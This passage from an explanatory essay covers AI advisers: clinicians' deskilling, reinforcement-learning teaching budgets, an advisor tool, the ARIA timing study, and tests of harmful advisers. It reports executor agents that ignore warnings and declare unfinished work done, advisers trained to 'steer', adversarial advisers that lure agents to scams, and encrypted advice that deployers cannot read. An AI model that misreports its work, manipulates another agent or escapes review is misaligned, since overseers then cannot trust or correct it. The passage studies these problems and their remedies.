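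Advice can also affect a person's skill, for better or worse. At Penda, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response in any category was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed between 45 and 50 per cent among the rest. Clinicians with the tool seem to have learned what would trigger a red response and dealt with it beforehand. They may have become better clinicians or learned to write notes that avoid red responses. Switching the tool off for a few weeks and comparing the two groups again would help distinguish these explanations.

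Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such tools could erode clinicians' skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in Poland among doctors who search the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. Before their hospitals introduced an AI that points out suspicious areas, the doctors found growths in 28 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found growths in only 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals could partly explain the drop.

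The form of an AI's help seems to affect how much people learn. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested different kinds of AI help with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. An ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48 per cent, but once it was taken away, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints written by teachers largely avoided that loss. Hints make sense for students because they are there to learn, but a patient with chest pain needs an answer.

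Constant advice may also make people think alike. In the bail experiment, workers without advice rated a defendant's risk as zero in 10.5 per cent of cases, and they were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never predicted zero. Workers who always saw its estimates almost stopped making these more accurate predictions, even in their first guesses, before they saw the estimates. Workers who got selective advice still predicted zero in 11 per cent of cases. A court that wants human judges to catch what its algorithm misses should be concerned that constant advice may gradually lead them to miss the same things.

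Selective advice can also help people build skill, because the adviser can withdraw as the person improves. Noti and Chen compare this to training wheels. Their program showed workers the algorithm's estimate less often as the workers' first estimates came closer to the algorithm's standard. The workers mostly got better at matching the algorithm, though, and their accuracy about the defendants themselves improved only slightly. Piumsomboon also wants support to fade as users become more competent.

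An employer that needs its staff to be able to work without the adviser should have them practice regularly without it and measure how well they do. The clinician treating bladder infections, for example, might choose the drug unaided for one patient in ten, while the adviser still checks for anything dangerous.

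## Advising another AI agent

An AI agent that advises another program still has to decide when to give advice. Computer scientists studied this decision years before language models could give advice, using programs that taught other programs to play games.

### Advice on a budget

In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) paired a program that had mastered a game with one just starting to learn it. Both used reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. The teacher watched the student play and could suggest a move, but only a fixed number of times. Torrey and Taylor hoped such programs would one day teach people, whose patience is limited. They also thought too much advice could hold back a student very different from its teacher.

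The simplest rule, early advising, uses up all the advice at the start, when the student knows least. Importance advising saves it for moments when the choice of move matters. The teacher measures importance as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Here s is the state of the game, a is a possible move, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the teacher expects after that move. In Pac-Man, the player collects points in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Suppose that at a junction the teacher expects 1,900 more points from going up and 1,880 from going left. The importance is 20, so the student can safely choose for itself. If there is a ghost to the left, the values might be 1,900 and 1,500, which gives an importance of 400. A teacher that gives advice only when the importance is above 200 would do so only in the second case.

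That advice is still wasted if the student was going to avoid the ghost anyway. Under a rule called mistake correcting, the student announces its move first, and the teacher speaks only if the moment is important and the move is wrong. The Coach in the bargaining experiment worked this way. In predictive advising, the teacher instead guesses the student's next move from its past behaviour. The guesses can be poor. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the teacher could expect to guess right about half the time at best, compared with a third of the time for random guessing.

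Torrey and Taylor found that the same amount of advice affected learning differently depending on when the teacher gave it. The choice of teacher also matters, and *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) found that a good way to choose one is by how much its results vary relative to their average.

Other researchers let the student ask for advice, but the student then has to recognize when it needs help. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) points out that a student's estimates of its own uncertainty change only as it learns, so they lag behind its needs and can't show precisely which advice would help. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* proposes that student and teacher decide together when to give advice, which reduces how much attention the teacher has to give. In *Learning on a Budget via Teacher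 Imitation* (2021), the student uses the advice it has already received to build a model that imitates the teacher.

Torrey and Taylor's student agents treated advice as a lucky experiment, so the teacher didn't have to convince them. But the effect of the advice didn't always last. A student that started with high estimates of every untried move's value would try the others and be slow to repeat the one the teacher had suggested, so Torrey and Taylor used students that started with low estimates.

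A language model working as an executor usually learns nothing permanent from advice, and it can read the advice and then do something else.

### How the advisor tool works

The advisor tool that Anthropic released in April 2026 leaves the timing to the executor. Suppose a company asks a cheap model to find out why its billing program sometimes charges customers twice. The executor reads a few files and decides that it wants help. According to Anthropic, the consultation then goes as follows:

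1. The executor calls the adviser. The call is empty, so the executor chooses when to ask but cannot put a question in the call.
2. The server sends the adviser the whole transcript, including the company's instructions, the list of the executor's tools, the results of using them and everything the executor has written so far.
3. The adviser, which has no tools, thinks and writes its advice. The server discards the thinking and passes on only the advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens (words or parts of words).
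4. The executor continues the task with the advice in its transcript.

The empty call keeps the executor from narrowing the adviser's attention. If the executor could ask "Is my fix for the rounding error right?", the adviser would focus on rounding, when the real fault might be that the program retries payments that have already gone through. An adviser that reads the whole transcript is more likely to notice this, but it still sees only what the executor has looked at. If the executor never opened the file that handles retries, the adviser can only suggest opening it.

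When a consultation fails, for example because the adviser is overloaded or the transcript is too long, the executor receives an error message and carries on without advice. The company's request still succeeds, so a company that relies on the adviser as a safety check has to watch for these errors itself.

The server rejects any pair in which the adviser is less capable than the executor. This rule makes sense for general planning, since a weaker adviser might lead a stronger executor to abandon a good plan. But it also excludes a weaker model that has information the stronger one lacks.

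### Weighing advice against evidence

Anthropic suggests instructions that a deployer can give the executor about how to treat advice. The executor should give it "serious weight", but depart from it if a step fails in practice or if a primary source, such as the file itself, contradicts a specific claim. The executor shouldn't reject the advice just because its own test passes, since the test may not check for the problem the adviser raised. If the billing executor tests its fix on a single payment, a pass does not show that the program handles retries correctly.

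When the executor's evidence conflicts with the adviser's advice, the executor should write down the conflict and call the adviser again rather than silently switch course. The adviser can then read about the conflict in the transcript and say which consideration decides the matter.

Most of this would also be sensible guidance for a junior doctor. The weak part is the second call, because it asks the adviser to judge a dispute about its own advice. This works if the adviser overlooked a line in a long transcript, but it will do little good if the adviser has a false belief about how the payment system works. In that case the executor, which is the only one of the two that can run tests, would learn more by running one that shows which of them is right.

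### Advice that the deployer cannot read

Some advisers, including Claude Opus 5.5, return encrypted advice. The server decrypts it for the executor, but the company that runs the executor can't read it. The company can read advice from an older adviser, Claude Opus 4.8.

When the advice is encrypted, the company can see that the executor asked for it, how long it was and what the executor did next, but can't read it. If the executor then refunds thousands of customers by mistake, the company can't tell whether the adviser recommended the refunds or warned against them. Anthropic states that, with an exception for certain models, its servers store nothing after the response, so the encrypted text may be the only copy. The company could tell the executor to restate the advice, but the restatement might leave out a warning that the executor ignored.

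A company that may have to account for an executor's actions should therefore choose an adviser whose advice it can read, even if that adviser is slightly less capable. For low-risk work, such as tidying up code that people will review anyway, a stronger adviser may be worth using even if the company can't read its advice.

### What the vendor's figures show

At the launch, Anthropic reported that its small model Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7 per cent alone on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and 41.2 per cent with Opus 4.6 as its adviser. The models had one attempt at each of the test's 1,266 problems. The pair scored 29 per cent lower than the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 working alone, but cost 85 per cent less per task.

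Sonnet, a stronger executor, gained less. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in nine languages, an Opus adviser raised its score by 2.7 percentage points and lowered the cost per task by 11.9 per cent. But the two setups also differed in other ways. Sonnet reasoned at length before answering only when it worked alone, and it received Anthropic's suggested coding instructions only when it had an adviser. These are also Anthropic's figures for its own product, so independent tests are more informative.

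### Learning when to consult

The most thorough independent test is of ARIA, a small separate program that decides, in place of the executor, when to consult the adviser. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, as the executor and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro as the adviser. ARIA decides whether to consult the adviser at contact points, which come before each new instruction to the executor, when progress stalls, and just before the executor delivers its work.

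ARIA ignores what the executor says about its own confidence, since models judge their own work poorly. It considers only three facts:

- how far the task has got (the first contact point, the next two, any later one, or delivery);
- whether the latest output shows an error, shows none, or does not exist yet; and
- whether the executor has already received advice.

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible states. For each state, ARIA learns whether consulting or staying silent leads to a better return, which is

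return = success − κ × number of consultations

Success is 1 if the executor solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, and κ is the penalty for each consultation. In the tests on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real faults in software, κ was about 0.029, so solving a task after three consultations scores 0.91, while failing without any scores 0. A consultation raises the expected score if it increases the chance of success by more than about three percentage points.

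ARIA learned from about 150 practice runs. It tried both options in the states it met, averaged the returns that followed, and then stuck with the option with the higher average. Neither language model changed. The table shows results averaged over three runs on 50 new tasks, with a limit of four consultations per task.

| Who decides when to consult | Consultations per task | Solved | Cost of 50 tasks |
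|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the executor works alone | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| The executor's own coordinating model | 0.41 | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| Chance | 2.53 | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| A rule to consult at every contact point | Up to 4 | 34.0% | $21.39 |
| A fixed rule based on Anthropic's guidance | 2.75 | 41.3% | $21.50 |
| ARIA | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| Nobody: the adviser does the task itself | None | 62.0% | $45.90 |

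Working alone, the adviser scored 62 points and the executor 18, a gap of 44. ARIA scored 48, which is 30 points more than the executor and 68.2 per cent of the gap. ARIA cost $22.09, or $10.61 more than the executor's $11.48. That increase is 30.8 per cent of the $34.42 difference in cost between the adviser and the executor.

A company could spend the same amount by giving a random 30.8 per cent of the tasks to the stronger model and the rest to the cheaper one. It would then recover only 30.8 per cent of the gap and solve about 32 per cent of the tasks. Each task ARIA solved cost about 92 cents, compared with $1.28 for the executor alone and $1.48 for the adviser alone.

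### Why the timing mattered

ARIA solved 20 percentage points more tasks than an executor that received nearly as much advice at random times. The timing of advice therefore matters, as Torrey and Taylor also concluded from their games. The rule to consult at every contact point shows this too. With a limit of four consultations, it amounts to early advising, because the executor uses them all at the first four contact points and has none left for the end of a longer task.

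On SWE-bench Verified, advice helped most at the end of a task. ARIA made more than half of its consultations just before delivery. When the executor worked alone, poor checking of its own work was the main cause of 86 per cent of its failures. Error messages don't prevent these failures, since a program can run without errors and still not fix the fault. If the adviser says before delivery that the work is off track, the executor can revise it once more, so some of the benefit may come from that extra round rather than from the advice.

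The best time for advice depends on the work. In simulated customer service for a phone company, ARIA made 82 per cent of its consultations in the middle of the task. It solved 93.3 per cent of these tasks, compared with 72.5 per cent for the executor alone and 85.8 per cent with random timing. On Terminal-Bench, a mixed set of command-line tasks, ARIA and the fixed rule both solved 34.7 per cent, compared with 30.7 per cent for random timing. Sowietzki and colleagues conclude that learned timing is most useful where similar decisions recur.

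They also conclude that timing matters more than the amount of advice, but this conclusion is less certain. When they raised the limit from four consultations to ten, the rule of consulting at every contact point solved 54.7 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks for about $28. That is more than ARIA solved, and still much cheaper than having the adviser do everything. A company that mainly wants its software fixed might prefer this rule, which needs no training.

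ARIA's results also depend on the penalty the formula sets for each consultation. When the penalty was five times as large, ARIA asked for 1.55 consultations per task and its success rate fell to 29.3 per cent. Three versions of ARIA trained on the same kind of task often disagreed about when to consult, so its 24 answers are better read as rough guidance than as facts about when advice helps. All the results come from one pair of models in one framework.

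### Executors that ask too little

In one condition, the model that coordinates the executor's work decided when to call the adviser. On SWE-bench Verified, it called the adviser only 0.41 times per task, and 77 per cent of those calls came in the last third of the task. Calls were about as rare on the other two benchmarks, and again came mostly late in the task.

The executor's requests for advice seem to have been worthwhile, since it solved about as many tasks as an executor given six times as much advice at random times. It apparently recognised some of the moments when it needed help but missed many others, as one would expect of a model that can't reliably notice its own false premises.

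Anthropic has seen the same reluctance in its own models, particularly on coding tasks. It recommends that the executor consult the advisor early, after looking around but before committing to an approach. On difficult tasks, it recommends a second consultation when the executor believes it has finished. The executor should save its work before the second consultation, in case the session ends while it waits.

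In Anthropic's tests, a short reminder before the second turn that the executor had not yet consulted the adviser raised the pass rate of Haiku 4.5 executors by about 7 percentage points. The same reminder made no measurable difference to Sonnet and slightly lowered the results of Opus, which already consulted the adviser about as often as it should.

Reminders can also come too early. Almost all the Haiku executors and three quarters of the Sonnet ones called the adviser as soon as they received the reminder, whether or not they had read enough for the adviser to say anything useful. On tasks where executors normally waited until the seventh turn or later, the early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. A stricter instruction to consult the adviser before first changing a file raised Haiku's coding results by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on a web-browsing test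 by about 4. Deployers therefore have to test the timing on their own kind of work, much as Penda's clinics had to find the right moment to alert their clinicians.

### Executors that ignore advice

An executor may ignore advice even when it arrives at the right time. On SWE-bench Verified, ignored advice was the main cause of 58 per cent of ARIA's remaining failures, or roughly 45 of the 78 tasks it failed over three runs. This figure is approximate because a language model from the adviser's family assigned the causes, and the researchers agreed with it in only 7 of the 10 ARIA failures they checked. In every case they checked where the last consultation warned that the work was off track, the executor had received the warning, changed nothing and declared the task finished.

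The executor would probably not have solved all of these tasks by following the advice better. If it had, the pair would have solved about 78 per cent, far more than the 62 per cent that the adviser solved alone. Some of the advice was probably wrong or too hard for the executor to carry out.

The executor ignored advice most often just before delivery, when it had already decided it was done. In the customer service tasks, where most advice came midway, it ignored less than 7 per cent of the advice. Similarly, people in the bargaining experiment rarely changed a decision after the Coach commented on it. An executor may therefore be more likely to take advice before it has made a decision, though the two kinds of task differ in many other ways.

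Advice on software is therefore most valuable at the final check, which is also when the executor is least likely to act on it. A deployer might address this with a rule in the surrounding software that prevents the executor from delivering its work until it has answered each objection, either by changing the work or by citing evidence. None of these studies tested such a rule. An executor might satisfy it with a fluent excuse, but the deployer would at least have a record of the excuse.

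### Training the adviser or the executor

Another approach is to train the adviser to give advice that works. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to advise larger commercial models that they could not modify. The small model writes several pieces of advice for a task, the larger model attempts the task with each, and a program scores the results. Training then makes the small model more likely to write the kind of advice that led to high scores.

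GPT-4.1 mini calculated people's taxes correctly in 64.8 per cent of cases alone, but in only 52.0 per cent when an untrained adviser commented on its first attempt. With a trained adviser, it reached 76.8 per cent. Asawa and colleagues then used the same trained adviser with a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, without training the adviser further, and the model's accuracy rose from 67.2 to 85.6 per cent. The test set contained only 25 tax cases, so the exact figures could easily change with a larger one.

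The researchers also trained an adviser to help agents fix software in fewer steps. An untrained adviser made Gemini 2.5 Flash faster, but the share of faults it fixed fell from 61.2 to 52.6 per cent. The trained one cut the average from 19.1 steps to 14.4 with no loss of success. For the stronger Gemini 3 Pro, the average fell from 31.7 to 26.3, or 17 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 24.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, but that is the reduction for Gemini 2.5 Flash.)

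These results show that an adviser doesn't need to be more capable than its executor if it knows something the executor doesn't. The benefit shrinks as that difference in knowledge gets smaller. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, a trained adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8. GPT-5 scored 46.2 without help and only 47.8 with it.

The training also changes how the small model advises. The model receives a reward when the executor gets the right answer, which depends partly on whether the executor follows the advice. If the executor often ignores a correct instruction, the adviser can get more reward by rewording it, or by recommending a second-best method that the executor will accept. That breaks the third condition in the definition of advice, so the paper's subtitle is accurate in calling the method "steering". Steering does little harm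 when everyone wants the same thing, such as a correct tax return. It would be more dangerous if the adviser were rewarded for something the executor's owner didn't want, such as sales of a particular product.

Developers can also train the executor. According to Sowietzki and colleagues, *SWE-Protégé* (Kon and colleagues, 2026) trains a small software-engineering model to recognise when it needs an expert's help and to act on the guidance it receives. This addresses both weaknesses that ARIA's results revealed, asking for too little help and not acting on advice. But an executor trained to act on guidance may also act on bad guidance.

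### Helpful and harmful advisers

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell helpful advisers from harmful ones. Six leading models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best offer among listings that included a scam, and pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Each model worked under three conditions: alone, with a GPT-5 adviser that was trying to help, and with a GPT-5 adviser that was trying to make it fail.

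The models succeeded about 71 per cent of the time when working alone. A helpful adviser raised this to 91 per cent, and a harmful one lowered it to about 31 per cent. A model's success alone did not correlate significantly with its success with a harmful adviser, so being good at a task gave little protection. Claude Opus 4.8's success fell by 75 percentage points on the dangerous websites but only 10 on the program changes. There were only four website tasks and ten of each other kind, so the results for single models are much less reliable than the averages.

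The agents could tell good advice from bad when asked. Robinson and colleagues had them rate each recommended action from −1 (would defeat the purpose of the task) to 1 (the best possible action). Harmful recommendations averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The researchers infer that the agents could judge the advice but trusted the adviser instead.

The first remedy tested was a sentence in the agent's instructions warning that the advice might be manipulative. The second, a "vigilance harness", splits the decision into separate queries. One identifies the action the adviser wants, another rates that action without access to the adviser's message, and a third chooses an action as if there were no adviser. If the chosen action differs from the one the adviser wants, the harness follows the adviser only when λ, its estimate of how useful the adviser is, exceeds τ, its estimate of how well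 the agent does alone.

The approximate success rates below follow from the average changes that the paper reports.

| | Harmful adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

With the harness, agents did nearly as well with a harmful adviser as with a helpful one, and in both cases about as well as they did alone. These results don't support the paper's claim that the harness keeps most of the benefit of good advice. An agent that ignored every adviser would get much the same results with less computation.

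The formula helps to explain why. The estimate λ starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.5 + v²/4 after one favourable rating v. If an agent succeeds alone 70 per cent of the time, the adviser needs a first rating of about 0.9 before the harness will follow it, but helpful advice averaged only 0.54. The shopping and programming tasks consist of a single choice, so there are no later ratings to raise the estimate. A harness that kept a record of how an adviser had performed on earlier tasks might do better.

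How suspicious an executor should be depends on who is advising it. Judged by success alone, the harness improves the average result only when at least a third of advisers are harmful, and the warning only when nearly half are. A scam or a virus does far more harm than a missed bargain, so the thresholds may be lower in practice. A company that has chosen its own adviser would probably get worse results by adding a general warning. An executor that reads advice from strangers, for instance on a public message board, needs some protection, and the simplest is to prevent it from acting on such advice at all.

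The findings of ignored warnings and misplaced trust are compatible. ARIA's executor mostly ignored advice about work it thought it had finished, while the agents in *Under the Influence* received advice before each choice. Deployers should measure agents' acceptance of good advice separately from their acceptance of bad advice, as they should with people, and for agents they should measure both at each stage of a task.

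### How executors differ from people

Pointless alerts in earlier tasks won't make an executor dismiss an important one, because it usually begins each task with a fresh transcript. A consultation also cost only about five cents in ARIA's software tests, whereas an alert takes up a clinician's time and attention. An adviser can therefore mention doubts to an executor that would not be worth a person's attention. Advice can still become excessive within one task. In the customer service tests, raising the limit from four consultations to ten lowered the success of the rule that consulted at every contact point.

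Shared blind spots are probably a bigger problem between two AI systems than between an AI and a person. A clinician can learn things from her patient that her adviser has no access to. The adviser in Anthropic's tool has only the executor's transcript and its own training to draw on, and both models are versions of Claude. If their training gave both the same false belief about a payment system, a consultation will only confirm it. The adviser also reads the executor's reasoning before forming its own view. In the doctors' trial, an AI that did this often repeated the doctor's diagnoses.

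Sowietzki and colleagues also used two models from one family, and did not measure how often both made the same mistake. Someone could measure this by giving the same tasks to advisers from several developers and counting the faults that each one misses. Until then, deployers should not treat an adviser's approval as an independent check. For important work, they could use an adviser from another company, or let the adviser read files for itself but not change them, so that it still only advises.

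The last difference is that no person is accountable for the executor's choice at the time it is made. A clinician who dismisses a warning knows that her hospital may ask her to explain why. An executor has nothing to lose by dismissing one, and the explanation it gives may not be the real reason. If the advice is also encrypted, nobody at the company can read what the executor dismissed.

The company can bring a person back in when the executor and its adviser disagree. For example, the software could hold any work the adviser has called off track until somebody has looked at it. The system would then be blocking an action, as hospital software does with some orders, but a person would make the final decision. If a reviewer had checked every failure that ARIA's executor caused by ignoring advice, she would have looked at about three software fixes in ten, which may be too many for routine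 work. The company with the faulty billing program could let the executor edit a test copy freely and call in a person only when it wants to charge customers or issue refunds.
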